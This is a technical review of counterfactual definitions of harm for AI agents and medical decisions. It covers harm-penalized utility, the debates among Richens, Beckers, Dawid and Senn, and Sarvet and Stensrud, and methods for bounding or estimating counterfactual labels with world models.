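Most of the gridworlds were deterministic, but patients differ in ways that no record shows. A label such as "the treatment killed the patient" therefore depends on the patient's hidden disturbance as well as on the default action. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define a measure of harm that uses both, and show how an agent can weigh that harm against the action's benefits.

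### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent. Half of that 40 percent recover anyway, so the overall recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 has the same recovery rate, because it cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

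Counting the harm requires a structural causal model. Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent hidden traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if they are robust or not resistant. A patient on treatment 2 recovers unless they are allergic.

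Anyone who dies on treatment 1 is therefore resistant and not robust, which describes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of patients. All of them would have died untreated, so treatment 1 harmed nobody. Anyone who dies on treatment 2 is allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust, so 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of all patients die on treatment 2 but would have lived untreated. They make up a fifth of the patients who would have lived untreated.

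| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

For a patient who has died, the label "the treatment killed the patient" has probability 0 after treatment 1 and 0.5 after treatment 2.

The 10 percent depends on allergy and robustness being independent. It would be 20 percent if only robust patients were allergic, and 0 if only the others were. The recovery rates would be the same in all three cases, so a trial can only put bounds on the harm.

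### The definition of counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a specific default, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. The harm done by action a in context x, given that outcome y followed, is

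h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced, and U is the affected person's utility. The sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed the default, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The max drops the cases in which the person would have been no better off. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, h is the probability that the patient would have lived, which is the event label defined earlier. With a finer utility scale, h also measures how much worse off the person is.

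Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit b. Averaging both over the possible outcomes gives the expected benefit and harm of an action before anyone takes it, and their difference is the action's advantage over the default:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

Both treatments raise survival from 0.5 to 0.8. This gain of 0.3 is the benefit minus the harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximizes expected utility considers only the difference, so it will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

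To change this, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalized utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ above 0, the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any harm aversion prefers treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent prefers it to doing nothing only when λ is below 3. A more harm-averse agent would withhold it, and half of the patients would die instead of a fifth.

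### An investment assistant

Richens and colleagues test whether penalizing risk could do the same job without counterfactuals. In their example, Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. By default, it leaves the investment alone.

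An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the trade, however much weight it gives to variance. The extra $10 doesn't change the variance, so the assistant prefers to change the size of the investment, and above a certain weight it cancels the investment. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because Alice loses every return she would have made above $80.

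The harm-averse assistant makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected harm of about $158 is small next to the expected gain of $1,900. It never cancels the trade, so harm aversion stops it from guarding Alice against losses the market would have caused anyway. But a low λ still leaves her exposed to very large losses.

### Why rewards for outcomes are not enough

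Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if one can compute it from data on contexts, actions and outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement-learning rewards and rewards learned from human feedback are both factual. A designer could try to build harm aversion into such an objective, for example by penalizing a death after treatment 2 more heavily than a death after treatment 1. This would work in the population described above.

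In a second population, treatment 1 fails only in robust patients, killing those in whom it fails, and the allergy to treatment 2 occurs only in people who would have died anyway. The recovery rates are still 50, 80 and 80 percent, so the designer's objective still favours treatment 1. But treatment 1 now kills 20 percent of all patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived, while treatment 2 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Retraining the agent in the new population would not help, because the outcome data look the same.

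Their Theorem 4 generalizes this argument. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximizing the objective can select a strictly harmful action. The theorem requires a default action and at least two alternatives. Outcomes must also matter enough to the user that, for any two of these three actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. This rules out, for instance, a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

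The proof gives the three actions equal expected utility and constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics. The first alternative does more harm than the second in one environment and less in the other. A factual objective ranks the two alternatives the same way in both environments, so it fails in at least one of them. Theorem 3, which concerns an agent that maximizes the user's own utility, needs only one alternative to the default. If that alternative sometimes does harm but has the same expected utility as the default, the agent has no reason to choose the default.

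Theorem 2 shows that an agent maximizing the harm-penalized utility never chooses a strictly harmful action, in any environment, as long as λ is above 0. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm, it would score higher, so the agent would choose it. The proof of Theorem 4 does not apply here because h differs between the two environments even though the outcome statistics are the same.

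Theorem 4 shows that a bad environment exists, but not that an agent is likely to encounter it or that the harm there would be large. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent computes h with the correct structural model of the new environment. An agent that learned its model from outcome data could not distinguish the two populations any better than the designer's objective could. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is known, and suggest penalizing an upper bound on the harm when it is not.

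### Choosing a drug dose

For a more realistic case, Richens and colleagues use a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, that other researchers had fitted to randomized trials. The improvement in a patient's symptoms is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where a is the daily dose in milligrams, f is a smooth curve and ε is noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random around their averages. Each pair of values describes one way of responding to the drug, and the same pair applies at every dose. The model can therefore compare a patient on a given dose with the same patient on the default dose of zero, and the noise cancels out.

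The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Harm rises steeply close to the most effective dose, so lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2 percent of the effect halves the harm, and losing 2 percent cuts it by 90 percent.

The harm was tiny to begin with, though. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, a dose of 19.3 mg improves symptoms by an average of about 10.4 points on the rating scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about 4 in 1,000 simulated patients do worse than they would have without the drug, so λ has to be as high as 100 to change the dose by 2 mg. The model's utility includes only symptom relief, so side effects do not count as harm. The example shows that the calculation is feasible for a continuous dose, but it is weak evidence that doctors are prescribing too much.

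### The second robber

Comparing an action with a default can clear someone who is plainly guilty. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The case of the coffee spilled in a car that would otherwise have crashed has the same structure.

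Richens and colleagues deal with this by following only some of the paths from action to outcome. They replay the events with Alice leaving the clubs alone, but keep Eve doing nothing, as she actually did. Bob keeps his clubs in this replay, so the harm is 1. In a world model, this means replaying other people's recorded actions instead of letting them react to the change.

Neither way of replaying is right in every case. In one example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two cases have the same causal model apart from the variable names. If the replay keeps Eve's actions as they really were, Alice harmed Bob in both cases. If it lets Eve react, Alice harmed him in neither. Most people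 would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" covers two questions, one about the direct effect of her action and one about its total effect. A designer who wants to label thousands of runs automatically has to decide in advance which effect each label measures.

### A default action or a default level of welfare

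The default needs a similar decision. Someone who keeps their own golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob fails to benefit him but does not harm him, whereas a shop clerk who withholds clubs that Bob has paid for does harm him. The causal model is again the same in both cases, and only the default differs.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue against measuring harm relative to a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did, so the measured harm is zero even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that measuring the drug's harm means comparing it with no drug. The same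 reaction can then count as harm from the drug but not as harm from departing from the guidelines. That is reasonable if the label includes the comparison used.

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, the level of welfare that a person can expect. Their definition has two conditions:

1. The person's actual utility is below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

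The second condition uses a definition of causation by Halpern, which lets one hold some facts at their actual values while changing the action. This handles pre-emption because one can hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs. Harm is "strict" if it also holds that the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The system gives its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the car will crash in 8. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured, though much less severely than if it had done nothing. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and the default utility is 1. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the other one, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly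 harm him, because without it his car would have hit the other one. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

Bob believes that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added to the car's options and he is right, the harm is strict. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a total harm of zero if the default is to do nothing, and 0.5 if the default is to alert Bob and his claim is true. Under either definition, the verdict depends on which alternatives the car ought to have had, which is what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about.

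Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition can classify an action as harmful when it caused no harm. In one of their counterexamples, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The rival definition holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. Under that assumption, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

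The definition also compares an action with every available alternative. A patient who dies on treatment 1 might have survived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 counts as harmful. With the hidden traits listed earlier and survival as the default, each treatment harms 16 percent of patients, and the difference that doctors care about disappears. Applying the definition can also take a lot of computation, because a program has to search through all the alternatives and all the sets of facts that it might hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect this to be manageable because models of harm will usually be small, but Richens and colleagues point out that even the aripiprazole model is infeasible to search because it has a continuous range of doses. Labelling large numbers of simulated runs takes much less computation with a single default action.

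### The objection from medical statistics

The statisticians Dawid and Senn reject the whole approach in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They mainly criticize the work of the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, but their argument also applies to Richens and colleagues. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, so nobody can observe whether the treatment harmed that patient. Dawid and Senn doubt that "what would have happened" is a meaningful quantity when outcomes involve chance. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and think doctors should instead choose the treatment with the best expected result for patients with the same known characteristics.

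Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, conclude that in general "more people will die" under policies that optimize counterfactual utilities. In one of their examples, 49 percent of a group of men recover with treatment and 21 percent recover without it. Suppose these are different men, so that 49 percent would recover only if treated and 21 percent only if untreated. A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit (λ = 2) compares 49 with 3 × 21 = 63 and withholds the treatment. The recovery rate is then 21 percent instead of 49.

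Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative they call interventionist harm, in which a treatment is harmful if it gives patients with the same relevant features a lower expected utility than no treatment would. Trials can measure this directly. Neither of the two treatments for the deadly disease is harmful by this standard, since both raise survival from 50 to 80 percent. The measure therefore cannot capture the preference for treatment 1 that Richens and colleagues started from.

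How much the objection matters depends on λ. A very small λ only affects the choice between treatments that are otherwise equally good, so it causes no extra deaths. A large λ can cause many, as with the agent that withholds treatment 2. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) claim in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The decisions can differ when someone gives harm more weight than an equal benefit, as harm aversion is meant to do.

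A further criticism concerns consistency. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

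They rank latent tuberculosis above both resistant forms. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to leave a patient better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and the same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A hospital that updated its standard of care after each comparison could end up with a treatment worse than the one it started with.

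This example counts how many patients are worse off but ignores the size of each loss, and it changes the baseline at each step. The harm-penalized utility includes the size of each loss. If the default stays fixed, the utility also gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking cannot cycle. The ranking can cycle again if a designer resets the default to whatever the agent did last.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the coherence of such preferences more generally. They prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the preferences are about everything that would happen under each decision, not only what does happen. They also answer an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a player of Russian roulette chooses between a 1 in 6 and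 a 1 in 7 chance of death. If the player gives half as much weight to being saved by the safer option as to being saved by the riskier one, and the two outcomes are independent, the riskier option has the higher expected utility, which is absurd.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. Bail prevents a rearrest in about 14 percent of cases and causes one in about 12 percent. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose it, because harm the state causes weighs more heavily than harm it fails to prevent. So weights that are absurd for the roulette player can be reasonable for another decision. This rebuts the charge of incoherence but not the ethical complaint, because a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to accept a lower chance of it so that the doctor can avoid causing a death.

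Labelling a finished run does not affect anyone's treatment, so the complaint about extra deaths applies only once someone uses the label to train or select an agent. The problem of observation applies to the label itself, since later evidence normally cannot show whether a particular patient would otherwise have lived. Dawid and Senn allow an exception for systems that are fully deterministic and completely understood. Richens and colleagues note that a simulation can meet this standard, because the hidden disturbance is known and one can rerun the same case with the other action. A designer can therefore check labels exactly for simulated patients, but labels for real patients are only as accurate as the causal model used to compute them.

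## Why an accurate world model may still not settle the label

For real patients, boats and robots, the causal model has to come from data, but even plenty of data doesn't make the labels exact. A world model can perfectly predict the distribution of outcomes under every action without determining what would have happened in a particular run.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates this with a boat in an unseen current. The boat sets out on a chosen heading, the current pushes it off course, and a camera records where it ends up. Before the move, the best prediction for any heading is an average over all the currents the boat might meet. Afterwards, the boat's position is evidence about the current it did meet. If the boat ended up in a no-entry zone, whether the choice of heading put it there depends on where another heading would have taken it in the same current. A standard world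 model doesn't use the observed position, so its prediction for the other heading is still the average over all possible currents.

### Two mechanisms that produce the same data

The proof needs only one number per run. Let the hidden disturbance U be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let the outcome under the action taken be Y(a) = U. Here are two possible mechanisms for the outcome under the alternative action a′:

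Y(a′) = U  or  Y(a′) = 1 − U

If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. A researcher who tries a′ many times therefore sees the same even spread of outcomes under both mechanisms. Each run has only one action, so no run shows Y(a) and Y(a′) together. The researcher cannot tell the two mechanisms apart however many runs they collect, and a model that fits one perfectly also fits the other.

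The two mechanisms give different counterfactual outcomes for individual runs. If the outcome under a was 0.9, the outcome under a′ would have been 0.9 by one mechanism and 0.1 by the other. Let the event be "the outcome exceeds 0.5", and let a′ be the default action. Whenever the event occurs, the label is false if Y(a′) = U and true if Y(a′) = 1 − U.

The data do not contain the coupling, the rule for which outcome under one action belongs with which outcome under another, given the same hidden disturbance. A generative world model turns random noise into outcomes, so one can work out which noise would have produced the observed outcome and feed it back in with the other action. But *Counterfactual World Models* proves that training does not determine the result of this replay. Swapping every noise value u for 1 − u under one action alone changes the result without changing the model's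 fit to the data. The problem disappears only when moves are deterministic, as in the Sokoban puzzles of Buesing and colleagues, where the layout was hidden but every push had a fixed result.

### How far outcome data narrow the answer

Outcome data do exclude some couplings. In the previous section, recovery rates of 80 percent with a treatment and 50 percent without it left the share of patients harmed anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. The harmed patients are those who would recover only without the treatment, so they are all among the 20 percent who die when treated. Their share therefore cannot exceed 20 percent.

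| Type of patient | Share if h = 0 | Share if h = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 30% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 30% | 50% |
| Recovers only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 20% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 0% |

Both columns give recovery rates of 80 and 50 percent. In general, if p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

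The range is even less helpful for the label "the treatment killed the patient". This label applies only to treated patients who died, and they make up 20 percent of the treated. Dividing 0 and 20 percent by this figure shows that the probability that the treatment killed a patient who died could be anywhere from 0 to 1, even with data from a perfect trial.

In some cases, the label can vary only within a narrow interval. Suppose a vase breaks 90 percent of the time when a robot bumps it, and 5 percent of the time in the baseline. Then in 85 to 90 percent of runs, the vase breaks with the bump but not in the baseline, and the label for a broken vase lies between 0.94 and 1 under every coupling. The interval is narrow because the vase rarely breaks in the baseline.

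Recording more about each run can also help. Suppose half the patients have a mild form of the disease, with recovery rates of 100 percent if treated and 90 percent if untreated, and half have a severe form, with rates of 60 and 10 percent. The overall rates are still 80 and 50 percent. The treatment harms none of the mild patients and at most 10 percent of the severe ones, or 5 percent of all patients. All the treated patients who die have the severe form, so the label's upper limit falls from 1 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

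### Reusing the surprise

For many physical systems, an assumption about forces can replace the missing coupling. *Counterfactual World Models* estimates the outcome under another action as

ŝ(a′) = s + μ(a′) − μ(a)

where s is the observed outcome and μ(a) is the world model's ordinary prediction for action a from the same starting point. The difference s − μ(a), called the residual, is the part of the outcome that the model did not expect. The formula adds it to the prediction for a′, which is why the paper calls the method residual reuse. Suppose the model predicts 10 metres north for a northerly heading and 10 metres east for an easterly one. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. The residual is 3 metres east, so on the easterly heading the boat would have travelled 13 metres east.

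This works if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces:

ds/dt = v(s, a) + b(s, ε)

Here v is the effect of the action a and b is the effect of the disturbance ε, and both may depend on the current state s. Over a short time the two effects add up. They influence each other only indirectly, because the boat's heading takes it to a place where the current may differ slightly. For a step of duration h, the root-mean-square error of the formula is at most 2Ch², where C bounds the size of these indirect effects. The disturbance moves the outcome by an amount proportional to h, so the share of its variance that remains unexplained shrinks with h². Halving a step that is already short cuts the limit on that share to about a quarter. No method that uses the same data can achieve a better worst-case rate.

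The assumption determines the counterfactual outcome where the data could not. In the example with U, both actions have an average outcome of 0.5, so the formula returns the observed outcome unchanged. This is correct if Y(a′) = U. If Y(a′) = 1 − U, the formula's mean squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome and always predicting 0.5.

The researchers tested the formula on images from physics simulators. They trained each world model on about 8,000 episodes, none of which showed two outcomes of the same event. To obtain the true counterfactual outcomes, they replayed each test event in the simulator with the same disturbance and a different action. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variance in these outcomes that the predictions explained. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), residual reuse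 raised R² from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent with the same world models. An ideal predictor with the true simulator but no access to the observed outcome reached about 50 percent. When the researchers replaced the observed outcome with one from a different disturbance, R² fell to between −15 and 6 percent, so the gain came from information about the particular event. A fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94 percent.

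A world model with a high R² can still give wrong answers to some yes-or-no questions. In another test, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. It succeeded in 35 to 69 percent of events using residual reuse, while a planner with the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14 to 23 percent.

The formula fails when the disturbance scales the command. If a worn motor delivers only 80 percent of the commanded amount and the model predicts the full amount, a command of 10 produces 8, a residual of −2. The formula then predicts 18 for a command of 20, but the motor would have delivered 16. When the researchers gave the robot hand a fault of this kind, R² dropped to 6–11 percent at best, compared with 41–42 percent for the uncorrected world models.

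It also fails when objects touch. In a simulator where a robot pushes a block, the disturbance can decide whether the pusher reaches the block. Even with exact average predictions, R² for three measures of the block's motion was 6, −16 and −44 percent, while predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20 to 39 percent. This matters for labels because collisions and breakages involve contact. If the boat has hit a pier, its final position depends on where the pier is, so it doesn't show how far the current would have carried the boat. A labeller would do better to take the residual from the last step before impact and use it to check whether the boat would have reached the pier on the other heading.

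Ordinary data can reveal some of these problems. If outcomes are more spread out after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. An equal spread doesn't rule these problems out, since U and 1 − U have the same spread. The data can also be misleading if a skipper felt the current and steered against it, because the predicted difference between headings then includes differences between the currents. The method covers one step at a time, so a long-horizon label needs further assumptions about how the disturbance continues.

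### The Gumbel-max convention

Many outcomes are categories, such as death or discharge, and one cannot add a residual to a category. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows how arbitrary the coupling can then be. Suppose a program chooses among four outcomes by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking which segment of that interval it falls in. The segments for outcomes 1 to 4 have lengths 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Outcome 2 occurred, so with the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. The same number gives outcome 3 under the alternative. If segment 4 came before segment 3, the number would give outcome 4. The order has no effect on any outcome's probability under either action, so no data could show which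 order is right.

Outcome 3 is an odd answer here, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the probabilities of outcomes i and j under the actual action, and p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ their probabilities under the alternative. If i occurred and p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ, then j could not have occurred under the alternative. An outcome can therefore replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor.

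Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. It then picks the outcome with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To replay a run, a program samples sets of g that would have produced the observed outcome, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and finds which outcome now has the highest value.

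Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish this model from any other with the same probabilities, so using it is a convention. That convention has a large effect on labels of harm. When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, which means that an action that raises the overall chance of recovery never prevents anyone's recovery. If 80 percent of people recover with treatment and 50 percent without it, the share harmed is therefore exactly 0. Gumbel-max labels would not attribute any death to the treatment, even if it were the one in the previous section that kills people with an allergy.

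Oberst and Sontag had a different aim, to find out why a learned treatment policy looked better than it was. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient had four vital signs and could receive antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient died if three vital signs were abnormal at once, and went home once all four were normal and treatment had stopped. The simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy. The researchers then hid blood glucose and diabetes from the data, learned a world model from the rest, and used that model to compute a new policy.

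Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the doctors', although it was much worse. Averaging over Gumbel-max replays gave the same wrong result, but the replays also showed its source. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. A different coupling would not have fixed this error, because it came from variables missing from the model.

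### Bounds over every compatible model

One can compute the range of answers over all couplings instead of choosing one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does this for each step of a run. It treats the hidden disturbance as a random choice among lookup tables, each listing the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model assigns a probability to each table. It is compatible with the data if, for every transition, the probabilities of the tables that contain it add up to its known probability. The bounds are the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities over all compatible models.

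Searching through the tables directly is infeasible, since a world with 16 states and 4 actions has about 10⁷⁷ of them. Lally and colleagues prove that the search always reduces to short formulas. If the actual and alternative actions can lead to no states in common, the formulas match those for the treatment. In that case, the counterfactual probability of an outcome lies between max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) and min(1, p/q), where q is the probability of the transition that occurred and p is the ordinary probability of the outcome under the alternative action.

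These bounds are often as wide as 0 to 1, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that the observed outcome never becomes less likely in the replay, and that a possible outcome that did not occur never becomes more likely. In one small example, an outcome has an ordinary probability of 0.6. Its counterfactual probability is 0.65 under the Gumbel-max model, anywhere from 0 to 1 without assumptions, and exactly 0.6 with both assumptions.

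The version without assumptions is safer for labeling harm. Stability alone forces the answer to 0 in the 80 and 50 percent case, so an interval that assumes stability can look precise while excluding the harm the designer is looking for. Dropping the assumptions may widen the intervals only slightly. In a sepsis model, the average width was 0.14 with or without them, excluding transitions whose upper bound was 0. In a very random gridworld, dropping them increased the average width from 0.55 to 0.65. Those widths are for single steps, and the uncertainty accumulates over a longer horizon.

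The analysis so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In their 2026 paper, Lally and colleagues estimate them from recorded runs, put a confidence interval around each, and compute bounds that cover both the sampling error and the unknown coupling. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90 percent confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with the same confidence, provided the two added assumptions hold. In a gridworld experiment, the researchers bounded the total reward that a better policy would have earned in 100 recorded runs. With a model learned from 10,000 runs, the average bounds were 183 and 398. With a million runs they were 241 and 389, close to the 249 and 387 that the exact probabilities give. More data of the same kind cannot close the remaining gap, because it comes from the unknown coupling.

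Lally and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for a run to turn out well. The Gumbel-max model often gave a number too small to guarantee a good outcome under every compatible model. An investigator using it could therefore blame a failure on a single action when changing that action might not have prevented the failure.

### Counterfactual world models that learn the coupling

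Several papers from 2026 train models to make counterfactual predictions directly, but "counterfactual" does not mean the same thing in all of them. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) only train a model to distinguish the results of different actions, and do not claim to identify individual counterfactuals.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train on pairs of outcomes that share the same noise but follow different actions. Producing such pairs usually requires a simulator. Kim and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They prove that the expected error is at most (1 + log|Ω|)/N, where N is the number of pairs and |Ω| is the number of candidate models. The bound assumes that one of the candidate models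 is correct.

Without pairs, they train an ordinary world model that generates the next state from noise, recover the noise behind the observed state, and generate again with another action. The error is then at most

(1 + Λ)ε + Λε_inv

where ε is the world model's error, ε_inv is the error in reproducing the observed state from the recovered noise, and Λ limits how much a difference between two disturbances can grow when the action changes. This looks like a guarantee for labels, but it measures the distance to the counterfactuals of some causal model that fits the data, which need not be the real one. In the example with U, a learned model that used 1 − U could have no error by this measure and still get every label wrong.

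Kim and colleagues do not need the real causal model for their purpose, which is to train an agent by comparing the reward it received with what other actions would have earned under the same luck. Training averages over many runs, and they prove that exact counterfactuals from any compatible causal model leave the average update unbiased. With a learned model, the bias in the update at each step is at most z_max · η, where η is the average error in the predicted rewards and z_max limits how strongly one action can change the policy. In a browser game about a running dinosaur, agents trained this way hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 percent for agents trained with an ordinary world model, although the second figure varied widely between training runs. Averaging does not reduce the error in a label this way, because a label describes a single run.

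Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, apply counterfactuals to harm. Their planner for a robot arm switches from its current plan ā to a new plan a only if the probability of harm is below a set limit. They define this probability as

π_harm = Pr[J(ξ, a) − J(ξ, ā) < −δ]

where J is the total reward, δ is the largest loss that does not count as harm, and ξ is the physical situation, including masses, friction and chance events. Both plans face the same ξ, so the probability depends on the coupling. To show that outcome data do not determine it, they compare two mechanisms in which U follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is U under both plans in one mechanism, and U under one plan and −U under the other in the second. If the outcome is the reward and δ is 1, the probability of harm is 0 when the plans share U and 31 percent when the sign flips. Simulating the plans with separate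 random draws gives 24 percent, which is wrong in both cases.

Yang and colleagues try to learn the coupling with a consistency check. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. But the mechanism with −U also passes this check, because flipping the sign twice restores the original value. Choosing between the two mechanisms still requires either outcome pairs from a simulator or a correct assumption about the physics. Yang and colleagues describe experiments that would measure how often the planner's switches do harm, but they report no results.

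### Reporting a label when the coupling is unknown

If nothing is known about the coupling, a label should be an interval. A designer who needs a true-or-false answer can compare the interval with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the broken vase, with a label of 0.94 to 1, counts as harm under every coupling, and the death of the severely ill patient, with a label of 0 to 0.25, counts as harm under none. The death of a patient about whom nothing else is recorded has a label of 0 to 1, so the accurate entry is "undetermined".

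Training an agent usually requires a single number, and Richens and colleagues suggest the upper bound. This is cautious about causing harm, but it can make the agent withhold a treatment that may harm nobody. If 80 percent of patients recover with treatment and 50 percent without it, the upper bound is 0.2, and an agent with a harm aversion λ above 1.5 would withhold the treatment. The lower bound in this example is 0, and using it would make the agent ignore harm altogether.

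The alternative is to adopt a coupling as a convention and record it with the label, for example "0, assuming monotonicity" or "13 metres east, assuming the current and the motor act as separate forces". The choice should be based on knowledge of the system, since the fit to outcome data cannot justify it. Monotonicity is reasonable for a treatment with no known way of causing harm, but not for a drug suspected of killing a minority of patients. A simulator that records its noise also contains a convention, because its code determines which outcomes share a random number.

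## Training a rover and a truck against a harm label, and what it costs

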